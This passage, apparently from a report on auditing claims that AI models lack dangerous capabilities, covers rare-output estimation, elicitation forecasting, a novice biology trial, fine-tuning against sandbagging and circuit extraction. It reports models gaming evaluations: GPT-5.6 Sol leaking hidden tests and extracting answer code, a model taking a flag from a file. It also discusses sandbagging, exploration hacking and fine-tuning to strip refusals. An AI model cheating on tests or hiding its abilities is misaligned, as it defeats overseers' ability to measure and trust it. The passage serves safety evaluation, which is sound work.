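A model in wide use may answer so many requests that even a rate of one in a million matters. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, looked for ways to estimate such rates without waiting for the event to happen. They used three small transformers, with one, two and four layers, and asked how often random inputs of a given kind would make the model choose a particular next token. They found the true probabilities by running about 4.3 billion inputs of each kind. They picked tokens with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, and allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs of the model. With so few runs, ordinary sampling would nearly always give an estimate of zero.

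In importance sampling, a tester searches for inputs that produce the rare token, samples them far more often than they naturally occur, and then corrects the estimate for the oversampling. Suppose the model outputs the token only after a trigger word that appears in one input in a million. The tester can put the trigger into half of the inputs and count each hit as two millionths of a hit. If 500 inputs out of 1,000 contain the trigger and all 500 produce the token, the estimate is 500 × 0.000002 / 1,000, or one in a million, which is the true rate.

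The other approach, activation extrapolation, does not need to find any input that produces the token. Its better version records the model's activations just before the output, splits each one into two parts and treats the parts as independent. It then recombines the parts to turn 65,536 recorded activations into more than 4 billion artificial ones, and counts how many would produce the token. In these experiments, importance sampling gave better estimates than activation extrapolation, and both beat ordinary sampling.

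Importance sampling is less useful to an auditor when the search finds no input that works, because the estimate is then zero. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that this happened often for the rarest tokens in the same three models. Wu and Hilton had replaced such zeros using a correction fitted to the true probabilities, which an auditor would not have. A zero from such a search is one more failed attempt at elicitation and should not go into a safety case as a measured probability.

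Parulekar and Liu's own method breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. It starts with a population of activations, keeps those that come closest to producing the token, makes varied copies of them and repeats. If one in ten survives each of six rounds, the estimate is one in a million. Its estimates were closer to the truth on average than those of activation extrapolation, which tends to overestimate, but they varied more from token to token. When Parulekar and Liu penalised underestimates much more heavily than overestimates, activation extrapolation scored better than their method. A safety auditor has reason to apply the heavier penalty, since an underestimate could lead to the release of a dangerous model, while an overestimate leads to more testing.

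All of this concerns single tokens and very small models. Writing an exploit takes thousands of tokens and depends on how a computer responds along the way. Parulekar and Liu cite work from 2026 on the probability of whole harmful replies, including a study by Angell and colleagues that applies importance sampling to a fixed prompt. That work does not yet estimate an agent's success rate on a long task.

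In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured the probability that a query would draw out a behaviour, rather than recording only whether it did. They call this the query's elicitation probability, and they measured it on full-sized models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A query that the model refuses 9,999 times in 10,000 looks harmless if someone tries it once, but its elicitation probability is 0.01%.

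In a large set of queries, most of the risk comes from the few with the highest elicitation probabilities. Let P(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. The method assumes that, for large n, −log P(n) falls as a power of n. It fits this curve to the ten highest probabilities in a test set and extends it to larger numbers of queries. Suppose, with invented figures, that the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10^-8 and the worst in 1,000 has one of 10^-4. The exponent halves when the number of queries increases tenfold. If this pattern continues, the worst query in 10,000 will have a probability of 10^-2, and the worst in 100,000 will elicit harmful output one time in ten. The method could thus predict a serious problem from a test of 1,000 queries that produced no harmful output.

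Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst result among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 86% of the time. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% of forecasts were that close and 34% were too low. For most of these tests, they measured the probability that the model would produce one particular harmful sentence, which takes little compute but misses other wordings of the same answer.

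The forecasts covered query sets at most 1,000 times larger than the test set, and they assumed that later queries come from the same source as the test queries. An attacker who adapts to the model's answers breaks that assumption. The models had mostly learned to refuse these requests, so the experiments forecast failures of refusal. To support an inability claim, an auditor would want to forecast successes on hard tasks, which Jones and colleagues did not test. The method also needs some elicitation probabilities above zero, so an auditor who cannot see token probabilities has no curve to fit if the model fails every attempt at every task.

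### A null result in a biology trial

Some negative claims are about a model's effect on people, such as the claim that it does not help novices do dangerous laboratory work. Researchers can test such a claim by giving the model to some novices and not to others. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the largest public trial of this kind. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading models of mid-2025 without safety classifiers. Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence.

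The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). This does not show that the models gave no help, because the ratio of the two success rates, 0.79, has a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is compatible with the models cutting the success rate by three quarters or raising it to more than two and a half times what it was without them.

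The interval is wide because so few people succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. Given the rate they saw in the internet group, they calculated that a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

Other results from the trial point towards a modest benefit. People with models did better at growing cells (69% against 55%), although the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. They also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 procedural steps that the researchers monitored. After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in one statistical model and estimated that language models multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval includes 1, which would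 mean no effect, so the trial does not establish that the models helped, but it gives even less support to a claim that they did not.

The trial can support a claim that these models do not triple the success rate of novices like these on a typical task. Whether that is reassuring depends on how much help would be too much. Anthropic's card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet suggests that the risk would stay acceptable if help multiplied success by 2.8 or less, and that a factor of 5 or more would add significant risk. The trial's upper limit of 2.62 is just below the first figure. However, Anthropic's figures cover the whole process of acquiring a weapon, whereas the trial left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory.

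The participants were also far from ideal users. They had four hours of training in using language models, and 40% of those with access never uploaded an image for a model to examine. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case for the most advanced models. The result does not cover skilled users, later models or software that guides a novice through the work.

### Weak prompts and missing tools

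The statistical limit applies only to the prompts and tools that the tester used. No matter how many times a model has failed, it may do far better with different software, as the Naptime project showed.

In a similar case from Anthropic's card, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved none of four challenges that involved breaking into several connected machines, even with up to 30 attempts at each. Anthropic also tested it on three larger simulated networks with a program called Incalmo, which handles the low-level details of an attack and leaves the model to choose the steps. With five attempts at each network, the model extracted all the target data from two of the three. The tasks differ, so the results don't cleanly measure what Incalmo added, and Anthropic notes that the program did not work outside these scenarios. Still, the truth of a claim that the model could not carry out an attack across a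 network would have depended on whether the elicitation budget included Incalmo.

The number of attempts also matters. A model that solves a task in 5% of attempts will usually look incapable if it is tested once, but it has a 79% chance of succeeding at least once in 30 attempts. Anthropic counted a cyber challenge as solved if any of up to 30 attempts worked. That suits a task such as finding a flag, where an attacker can tell which attempt succeeded. An average over attempts is more informative when it is hard to tell which answer is good.

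Critics of developers' reports often argue that developers get less out of their models than outsiders do. One example they give is Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which they say scored 0.21 on a set of research engineering tasks when Anthropic tested it and 0.51 when METR did. A score of 0 matches the starting solution given to the model, and a score of 1 matches an expert's solution. If both figures measured the same thing, Anthropic missed more than half of the model's ability.

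The card only partly supports this. Its text does not contain the figure 0.21, but it reports an average of 0.2386 for the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet and calls this a very mild improvement on the older model, within the noise. Anthropic ran a modified set of four tasks from METR's RE-Bench and says that differences in infrastructure make its scores "not directly comparable" to METR's. Some of the gap may therefore come from the modified tasks or the computers rather than from weak prompting. This does not make the result better evidence of inability, because if infrastructure can shift a score that much, a low score may reflect the infrastructure. An auditor should ask for both setups to be run on identical tasks before relying on such a score.

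Reading the failed attempts is often the quickest way to find weak elicitation. For example, Anthropic observed that its model tended to stop after extracting only part of the data from a network. A tester who sees this can change the instructions or have the software check for missing data, then try again on new tasks. Failures caused by a fault in the test itself don't count towards the limit. Suppose 60 of M's 300 failures are debugger crashes. The remaining 240 give an upper limit of 1.24%, which no longer supports a claim of under 1%.

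### How the scoring of cheating changes a result

Evaluators may disagree about what counts as a success even when they have every transcript. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it can complete half the time, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person. It is not how long the model can keep running (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026).

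METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

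METR usually counts such attempts as failures, which gives a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval of 5 to 40 hours. If it counts them as successes, the estimate exceeds 270 hours, far beyond what its tasks can measure reliably. If it discards them, several of the longest and most informative tasks have no data left, and the estimate is 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR does not regard any of the three estimates as a robust measurement.

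Suppose someone claimed that Sol could not complete half of all tasks that take a person 50 hours. The first estimate would support the claim, because its whole interval lies below 50 hours, but the other two would not. Counting cheating as failure makes sense for comparing models, because it stops a model from getting credit for work it did not do. For an inability claim, though, it can understate what the model can do, which is the more dangerous error. A model that took a shortcut might also have been able to solve the task properly, so the attempt does not show that it couldn't. In cybersecurity, breaking into the system that holds the answers may even be an example of the ability under test. An auditor should ask for the result under each scoring rule, and for the affected tasks to be rerun with the loophole closed.

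METR still judged that Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The judgement may be reasonable, but the time-horizon test contributed little to it. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says the review concerned confidential information and changed none of its conclusions. But it acknowledges that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information, and that readers should not take the evaluation as formal oversight.

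### What a report of failed tests should contain

As models' scores rose, it became harder for developers to rely on low scores. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* gives the example of LAB-Bench, a set of biology questions released in July 2024. By September, OpenAI's o1-preview had scored 75% on correcting errors in laboratory instructions, close to human experts' 79%. Critics have also complained that companies publish scores without explaining why those scores indicate safety or what score would have changed their minds.

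Anthropic concluded from its biology tests that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was well short of the level that would require stronger safeguards, known as ASL-3. That conclusion may have been right, but a reader could not have derived it from the individual thresholds. The model beat the human baseline on a set of virology questions. On a long virology task it scored 69.7%, between the 50% below which Anthropic would rule out ASL-3 and the 80% above which it would rule it in. Anthropic stopped using LAB-Bench as a rule-out test because scores had become too high. It relied instead on the overall picture, especially the finding that nobody in its planning trials, with or without the model, produced a convincing plan free of critical errors.

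An auditor should ask for each test's threshold, the date the developer set it, and an explanation of how the tests combine into a decision. The report should include a rule for scores that fall between two thresholds and for tests that become too easy. Each threshold also needs a margin for chance, so that 4 successes in 30 attempts are not taken as proof that the true success rate is below 20%.

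Scores on behavioural tests cannot be interpreted without a human baseline. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave better answers than experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, below the threshold of 27 that Anthropic had set. Evaluators should report who the people in the baseline were, how long they had and which tools they used.

The auditor should receive full transcripts of every attempt, not a selection made by the developer. Transcripts are the only way to tell an inability to solve a task from a refusal, a broken tool or an early stop, and they can reveal cheating that is not visible in the score. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for instance, found the flag for one cyber challenge in a file, without exploiting the intended flaw.

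For each task, the report should give the number of attempts, the number of successes, and any attempts the testers excluded, with reasons. It should also confirm that the test kept to the terms of the agreed claim and give the details needed to repeat it, such as the exact prompts, the method for choosing tokens and the scoring rule. A description of what the testers tried and abandoned would help the auditor judge whether more effort was still raising the score when testing stopped.

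Some of this material is dangerous to publish. Anthropic withholds certain thresholds and results on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but it says it shares the complete assessment with its outside testing partners. An auditor can work under the same arrangement. Without the thresholds, an auditor can confirm the model's scores but not that they rule out the capability.

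## Using further training to bring out a hidden capability

A model that refuses, sandbags or has a strong habit of answering in some other way may fail to show a capability it has on every prompt an auditor tries. Fine-tuning avoids this problem because, when the model gives a poor answer, it adjusts the weights to make a better one more likely, whether or not the model was trying.

If attackers could fine-tune the model themselves, the auditor's training run also stands in for theirs.

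### The steps of a training test

The auditor collects tasks from the family named in the claim and splits them at random. The model trains on one part, and the auditor keeps the rest for the final test, because a model can memorise the answers to tasks it has trained on.

The auditor obtains demonstrations, which are good solutions written by an expert or a stronger model. In supervised fine-tuning, the model being tested learns to reproduce these solutions token by token. If nobody can write good solutions but someone can recognise them, the auditor can use reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts, a person or program scores them, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The auditor can also use supervised fine-tuning first and then reinforcement learning.

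Finally, the auditor tests the model on the held-out tasks and puts at least two other models through the same procedure. One is a positive control, a model known to have the skill but not to show it. If its score doesn't rise, the training was too weak to reveal the skill, and the lack of improvement in the audited model is little evidence that it lacks the skill. The other is a negative control, a model known to lack the skill, whose improvement measures how much the training itself teaches.

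### Experiments with password-locked models

Password-locked models can serve as positive controls, because researchers know their true ability. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues tested how well training brings out a hidden capability without the password in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024). Their main experiments used models with about 7 billion weights, which answered like much weaker models unless the password was in the prompt. The tasks were writing code, solving maths problems, explaining errors in code and answering multiple-choice questions on academic subjects.

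On tasks that required a long answer, training on one good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance, and training on 512 was not much better than training on four. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a single letter carries less information than a full solution and is easier to memorise. Putting solved examples in the prompt without training the model did not raise scores.

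The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than the number. When Greenblatt and colleagues trained the locked models on solutions from a weaker model, Llama 7B, the locked models outperformed Llama 7B but often remained far below their true ability. The researchers note that this result weakens an evaluation of Claude 3 in which Anthropic fine-tuned the model on demonstrations from an earlier Claude.

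Training on demonstrations of one type of maths problem also restored performance on the other types, and this usually worked even when each type had its own password. But demonstrations from a subject in which the model had never been locked had much less effect. An auditor who suspects a model of hiding its ability to write exploits therefore can't rely on training it on ordinary programming tasks, because it may already be doing its best on them.

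Reinforcement learning was less reliable. In one version, the model wrote 640 answers in each of 50 rounds and trained on the best 64. This recovered most of the hidden performance in writing code and explaining errors, as long as the locked model's initial answers were not too poor. On maths, models that imitated a very weak model rarely produced a correct solution, so training had little to reward and recovered much less. It recovered nothing from models that output random tokens when locked.

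Fifty rounds of reinforcement learning with 640 answers each give 32,000 answers. A model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts would have about 32 successes even if it never improved. A model that succeeds once in a million would have about a 97% chance of producing none, in which case training would have nothing to reinforce. An auditor who reports that reinforcement learning made no difference should also report how many attempts earned a reward.

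A model could cause the same problem on purpose by never trying the approaches that work, which researchers call exploration hacking. The auditor can suggest specific approaches and check that the model follows them. Adding mediocre demonstrations can also help, and Greenblatt and colleagues found that it often led to high scores in fewer steps than reinforcement learning alone.

Naturally hidden capabilities may be harder to bring out than those deliberately locked behind a password. The locked models had been trained to do the tasks well when given the password, so they probably needed little further training to do them without it. In a toy task, Greenblatt and colleagues found that small models locked from the start of training took two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock as models locked by fine-tuning, though the total was still small.

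*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter et al., 2025) tested models whose hidden capabilities were harder to elicit. Prompting still worked on multiple-choice questions, but only fine-tuning brought out the ability to write code. The paper recommends fine-tuning whenever the auditor has the necessary access. The UK AI Security Institute has since used models with hidden capabilities in a contest between two teams.

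### When the score after training is an upper limit

Suppose M, the imaginary model in the cyber claim, scores 30% on the held-out tasks after training. The auditor must make certain assumptions to treat 30% as roughly the most M could do.

This method assumes that if the model, M, underperforms in the test, it also underperforms during training, since otherwise training has nothing to correct. Suppose the auditor has ten tasks and trains M on five of them. M might do its best on nine and sandbag only on the most sensitive one, such as secretly coordinating with other copies of itself. If that task is in the test set, training will never penalise M for sandbagging on it. Splitting the tasks at random helps only if there are enough tasks of each kind.

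Supervised fine-tuning can also fail to bring out a hidden capability because the model trains on text that someone else wrote, but in the test it has to continue its own. If the model can tell the difference, it might imitate the demonstrations closely in training and still give poor answers in the test. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem because the model trains on its own attempts.

The auditor must also assume that training penalises underperformance. This is reasonable for the cyber task, where a program can check whether M retrieved the secret string, but much less so for a task such as planning a year-long research project. If the graders can't tell an excellent plan from a decent one, both get the same reward, so training doesn't penalise M for producing the decent one. Training on demonstrations doesn't solve this, because it moves M towards the standard of the people who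 wrote them, just as training on Llama 7B's solutions limited the locked models. It may even make M worse if its best method is one no person would use, such as trying thousands of small variations.

For tasks without checkable answers, the score after training may reflect the limits of the graders or demonstrators rather than those of M. Graders can partly compensate by taking more time than M did, for example by spending a week evaluating a plan that M wrote in five minutes. That may be enough while M is weaker than the experts, but it is less likely to be enough once M surpasses them.

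Even with a good training signal, training may not change a model's behaviour. If the model sandbags on one task in 500, fixing this would barely lower its average training loss, so training may leave the sandbagging in place. Some abilities, such as learning from a month of work, may also be impossible to train directly because no training run lasts long enough to exercise them. In principle, a model could also interfere with its own training to protect its behaviour, though this would probably take very advanced skills.

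The password-locked experiments are good evidence that training on high-quality demonstrations of the right tasks can remove underperformance. But when nobody knows a model's true ability, an auditor can't tell from these experiments whether their own demonstrations meet those conditions.

### Revealing a skill or teaching it

If M's score rises after training, the developer may object that the auditor taught M the skill. The same objection can apply to prompts. Greenblatt and colleagues count a model as having a capability if some "reasonable" prompt brings it out, meaning one that doesn't supply the capability. A prompt telling a model to translate French like a professional is reasonable, but one containing a French–English dictionary is not.

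The type of training is not enough to determine whether it brought out a hidden capability or created a new one. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that supervised fine-tuning can give a model behaviour it would never have produced by itself, while reinforcement learning may only make existing behaviour more frequent.

How quickly a model learns a task is a better guide to whether it already had the capability. *Bits That Count* reports that when a model already has the capability, a single example can often unlock much of its maximum performance. Changing very little of the model can also bring out a capability. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, training just 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the performance gap.

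Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, give a way to measure how much a model learns about a task during training. It uses the model's loss on each example, which is −log₂ of the probability the model gave to the correct answer. A probability of 50% gives a loss of 1 bit, and a probability near 100% gives a loss near zero. The excess description length, or EDL, is

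EDL = (ℓ₁ − L) + (ℓ₂ − L) + … + (ℓₙ − L)

where ℓᵢ is the loss on example i just before the model trains on it, and L is the trained model's average loss on new examples.

Suppose two models have to choose the closing quotation mark for a Python string, and at first both give each mark a probability of 50%. One model's loss stays at 1 bit for four examples, then drops to 0.03 and stays there. Its EDL is 4 × 0.97, or about 4 bits. The other's loss falls steadily from 1 to 0.03 over 1,000 examples, for an EDL of about 485 bits. The two models' scores match both before and after training, but the first probably had most of the skill already.

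A low EDL does not prove that training brought out a hidden capability, because a model that learns nothing also has an EDL near zero. An auditor should count a low EDL as evidence only if the model also clearly improves on new examples. Donoway and colleagues warn that a model may improve quickly at first just because it is learning the format of the answers. EDL also depends on the training method, so it is useful only for comparing models trained in the same way.

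Whether the training brought out an existing capability or taught a new one makes no difference to a claim that the capability is "not elicitable" within limits that allow that training. It matters a great deal to a claim that the original weights contain no mechanism for the task. It also matters when a model relearns something its developer tried to remove, and when an auditor wants to know how easily an attacker could get the same result.

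### A worked comparison with a control

Suppose M's developer now wants to publish the weights, so the elicitation budget has to include fine-tuning. The auditor trains M and two control models of similar size and general programming ability on demonstrations of the cyber task from the original claim. The negative control's original training data contained nothing on memory flaws, and the positive control is a password-locked model that can do the task. Before training on the demonstrations, the auditor trains all three models on unrelated tasks with the same tools and answer format, so that learning the format isn't mistaken for a hidden skill.

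The auditor then tests each model on 400 held-out tasks, with these invented results:

| Demonstrations | M | Lacks the skill | Has the skill, but locked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 31% | 3% | 38% |
| 16 | 44% | 5% | 47% |
| 64 | 47% | 12% | 49% |
| 256 | 49% | 29% | 50% |
| 1,024 | 50% | 45% | 50% |

After training on four demonstrations, M scores 28 points higher than the negative control. With 400 tasks per model, the 95% interval for that gap is about 23 to 33 points, but this accounts only for chance variation in the test tasks. Those four demonstrations might happen to suit M, so the auditor should repeat the training with several different sets of four and include the variation between runs in the interval.

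Before training, the auditor should decide how large a gap between M's score and the negative control's would count as evidence of a hidden capability. One reasonable rule requires that the whole 95% interval for the gap lie above 10 points at some stage within the first 16 demonstrations, and that the negative control need at least ten times as many demonstrations to match M's score at that stage. M meets both conditions. It reached 31% after 4 demonstrations, and the negative control still hasn't reached that score after 256, which is 64 times as many. If the auditor had compared the models only after 1,024 demonstrations, the gap would have been just 5 points.

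M might learn faster than the negative control in general. To check, the auditor can teach both models a skill that neither could already have, such as using a programming language invented for the test. If M also learns this new skill much faster, the gap on the cyber task is weaker evidence of a hidden skill.

If M's curve had instead stayed close to the negative control's, the auditor would have reason to think M had no hidden skill that this training could reveal, because the positive control's rapid rise shows that the training can reveal hidden skill. But the developer's original claim of a success rate under 1% would still be false for the new budget, because even a model that started with no skill reached 45%.

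### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

In 2025, OpenAI planned to publish the weights of a model called gpt-oss-120b. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to make the model as dangerous as possible before attackers could, to find out whether it could reach OpenAI's High level. In biology, that level means giving novices meaningful help to create known biological threats.

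They imagined a skilled attacker with good training software and a computing budget in the millions of dollars who could not build such a model from scratch. They used reinforcement learning to stop the model from refusing, then trained it separately for biology and cyberattacks. For biology, they used specialist data and taught the model to use web searches better. For cyberattacks, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges.

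Training greatly improved the model's score on a set of long-form questions about biological threats. The release version scored zero because it refused to answer, while the trained version beat the experts' baseline of roughly 20%. Wallace and colleagues attribute the biology gains partly to the model no longer refusing and partly to greater ability. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that every model tested scored below the median expert's 42% at finding errors in laboratory instructions, including the trained one, which had seen similar material in training.

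Training barely helped in cybersecurity. The model's score on professional-level challenges rose slightly, within the margin of error, and it never completed a simulated network attack without hints. Supervised fine-tuning and better software each added four percentage points at most. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up on promising approaches too soon.

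The model would do better with more attempts, however. Wallace and colleagues fitted a curve to its results and estimated that it would solve 75% of the professional challenges if given 367 attempts at each. They think that many attempts could be practical for an attacker using a private machine to search public code for flaws, but would deter one who needs to stay unnoticed on a live system.

OpenAI concluded that the trained model did not reach High in either field. It based much of this conclusion on a comparison with o3, an earlier model it had rated below High. The trained gpt-oss scored lower than o3 on most of OpenAI's tests, but about the same on average on four biology tests run with the non-profit SecureBio. If OpenAI had underestimated o3, it might therefore have underestimated gpt-oss too.

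The study also reports no positive control for the cyber training, so the small effect could mean either that the model had little hidden capability or that the training brought it out poorly. The biology gains show that OpenAI's general approach can work, but they came largely from web searches and from ending refusals, and gpt-oss had never refused the cyber tasks. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was limited and that more elaborate software might have done better. The model card says the capture-the-flag scores are probably lower bounds. The study is evidence of what one well-funded team could elicit in 2025, but the weights will remain public as training methods improve.

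### What the outside reviewers checked

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review its method, but not to repeat the training. OpenAI explains in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that few organisations outside the major AI developers have the infrastructure and expertise for such large experiments. The reviewers saw a draft of the study, details of the training data and results from an earlier model trained in the same way. They could also question the researchers in a one-hour session.

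OpenAI received 22 recommendations and acted on 11. METR (2025) made 17 of them and classed six as urgent. One was to train the model on material closer to ProtocolQA, a test of finding errors in laboratory instructions. ProtocolQA was the only one of four biology tests on which o3 had not beaten experts, so a higher score there could have changed the rating. OpenAI added training data of that kind. It also followed METR's recommendation to separate failures caused by refusal from those caused by lack of ability.

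METR considered five of its six urgent recommendations implemented. The exception was its request for clear criteria for the High level. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but it did not share them or explain how it had chosen them.

The review had other limits. OpenAI accepted only suggestions it could carry out within 14 working days, and METR did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea. METR also needed OpenAI's approval to publish, as it did for its later test of GPT-5.6 Sol. At OpenAI's request, METR removed one reference to an earlier draft, but it says its conclusions did not change.

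The reviewers' work is evidence that OpenAI's method was reasonable and improved under criticism, but the reviewers did not independently replicate the result. Since gpt-oss was released, anyone with enough money and expertise has been able to attempt a replication. A single training run that brought gpt-oss to High capability within the stated budget would refute OpenAI's claim.

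## Extracting a circuit and measuring how faithful and how small it is

Fine-tuning can bring out a capability without showing where in the network it comes from. Circuit extraction leaves the weights unchanged and searches for the components that produce a behaviour. A developer might use the resulting circuit to support a negative claim, for example that nothing in the file except the opening quotation mark affects which closing mark M produces. How well the circuit supports such a claim depends on how the developer searched for it and how much of M's behaviour it accounts for.

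### One extraction, step by step

To find the quotation-mark circuit, Gao and colleagues started with a task and a way to score it. Their prompts come in pairs that differ only in the opening mark, and the score is the model's loss on the closing mark. The loss uses the natural logarithm, so a model that gives each mark a probability of 50% has a loss of 0.69.

The researchers then decide what an ablated component should output.

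| Ablation | What replaces the component's activity | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zero | Many components are never near zero, so the rest of the network receives values it has never had to handle. |
| Mean | The component's average over many inputs | Any constant contribution stays in place and goes unnoticed. |
| Resampled | The component's value on a different input | The result depends on which input supplies the value. |

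Suppose a neuron's activity always lies between 4.8 and 5.2, and later layers work properly only if it is about 5. Setting it to zero would break the model, so a search that uses zero ablation may have to keep the neuron in the circuit. Mean ablation holds the neuron at about 5, so a search that uses it can leave the neuron out even though later layers depend on it.

A resampled value can come from a random input. This test is demanding because everything outside the circuit keeps varying, and in early experiments Gao and colleagues found it much harder to satisfy than mean ablation. Swapping values between the two prompts of a pair is an easier test, but it misses anything the prompts share. In one of their tasks, the model should follow a variable's name with `.add` if the variable is a set and with `+=` if it is a string. Both prompts in a pair use the same name, so swapping values cannot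 reveal the part of the circuit that copies the name to the end of the text. Mean ablation gave them more complete circuits.

The next step is to find the nodes that the task needs. Even 100 nodes have about 10^30 possible subsets, so nobody can try them all. Gao and colleagues attach an adjustable number to each node. If the number is positive, the node works normally. Otherwise they hold it at its average for every prompt and every position in the text. Training adjusts these numbers, with the model's weights fixed, to minimise

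task loss + λ × k

where k is the number of nodes kept and λ is the sparsity penalty, the amount of loss that a node must save to be worth keeping. An on/off switch has no slope for training to follow, so the method substitutes the slope of a smooth curve.

Suppose a search picks the circuit with the lowest total of loss plus λ times the number of nodes, where the researcher sets λ. One circuit has 12 nodes and a loss of 0.15, and another has 40 nodes and a loss of 0.10. With λ at 0.001, their totals are 0.162 and 0.140, so the search picks the larger circuit. With λ at 0.002, the totals are 0.174 and 0.180, so it picks the smaller one, even though the model is the same.

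After this training, Gao and colleagues look for the circuit size that exactly meets a target loss, usually 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about 86%. They rescale the circuit's final outputs to correct its confidence, but acknowledge that it is unclear whether this is justified in general. Repeating the search with other targets gives a curve of loss against size.

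### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

To compare circuits across tasks, researchers need scores that don't depend on how easy each task is to guess. Four measurements are enough to calculate them. Let *full* be the intact model's probability of choosing the right mark and *none* its probability when every node is ablated. Let *circuit* be the probability when only the circuit's nodes work, and *rest* the probability when only the other nodes work. Then

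faithfulness = (circuit − none) / (full − none)

completeness = (full − rest) / (full − none)

Suppose the intact model gives the right mark a probability of 0.98, and a model with every node ablated gives it 0.50. The probability is 0.86 with only the circuit working and 0.74 with only the rest of the model working. The circuit's faithfulness is (0.86 − 0.50) / (0.98 − 0.50), or 75%. Its completeness is (0.74 − 0.50) / (0.98 − 0.50), or 50%, which means that half of the model's advantage over guessing survives without the circuit.

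Some researchers divide the circuit's score by the full model's. In this example that gives 0.86 / 0.98, or 88%, but the same formula gives 51% for a circuit with no nodes. An auditor should check which formula a developer used.

Faithfulness can exceed 100% if the ablated components were making the right answer less likely. A circuit that scores 110% departs from the model's behaviour, just as one that scores 90% does.

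A circuit is minimal if removing any of its nodes would noticeably lower its score. Extra nodes may have nothing to do with the task, so they can mislead anyone who draws conclusions from what the circuit contains. Gao and colleagues found that their pruning left a few such nodes, which they removed by hand from the circuits they studied most closely.

### Circuits in weight-sparse transformers

Circuits in ordinary language models tend to be large because almost every weight is non-zero, so each neuron connects to almost everything around it. Gao and colleagues trained weight-sparse models by setting all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero after each training step, leaving about one weight in 1,000 non-zero in the sparsest. Each neuron then has only a few connections, so it cannot spread a concept across hundreds of places.

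They wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations of some Python code. Besides closing strings, the tasks include deciding whether a file should open for reading or writing, and telling a `for` loop from a `while` loop. They then compared a weight-sparse model with a dense model that was equally good at predicting Python code in general. At any given task loss, the sparse model's circuits were on average about 16 times smaller, measured by the number of edges (the non-zero weights that connect a circuit's nodes).

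Gao and colleagues interpreted three circuits by hand, including the one with 12 nodes and 9 edges. They chose these three because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each. They could only partly interpret the least tidy one, which tracks whether a variable is a set or a string.

The best evidence that these circuits describe the models comes from a task about closing brackets in Python. A flat list ends with one closing bracket, while a nested list may need two. In this task's circuit, an attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a later head makes the model write two closing brackets if the average is high enough.

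This method is weak on long inputs because the average falls as tokens are added. Two open brackets give an average of 0.1 among 20 tokens but only 0.01 among 200. If this account of the circuit is right, the model should mistake a long nested list for a flat one and close it with a single bracket. Gao and colleagues tested the whole model, with nothing ablated, and it made this mistake. The account also implied that stray open brackets in a comment would have the opposite effect, and such a comment made the model close a flat list with two brackets.

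The circuit was not selected for predicting these errors, so its success in predicting them is stronger evidence than a high faithfulness score on the original prompts. A good circuit could also help support a claim that a model lacks a capability, by pointing to failures that a tester might otherwise miss. Someone who tested only short lists would have had no reason to suspect that the model could not close long ones.

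Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists. This suggests they average brackets in a similar way, though models that work differently could share the weakness.

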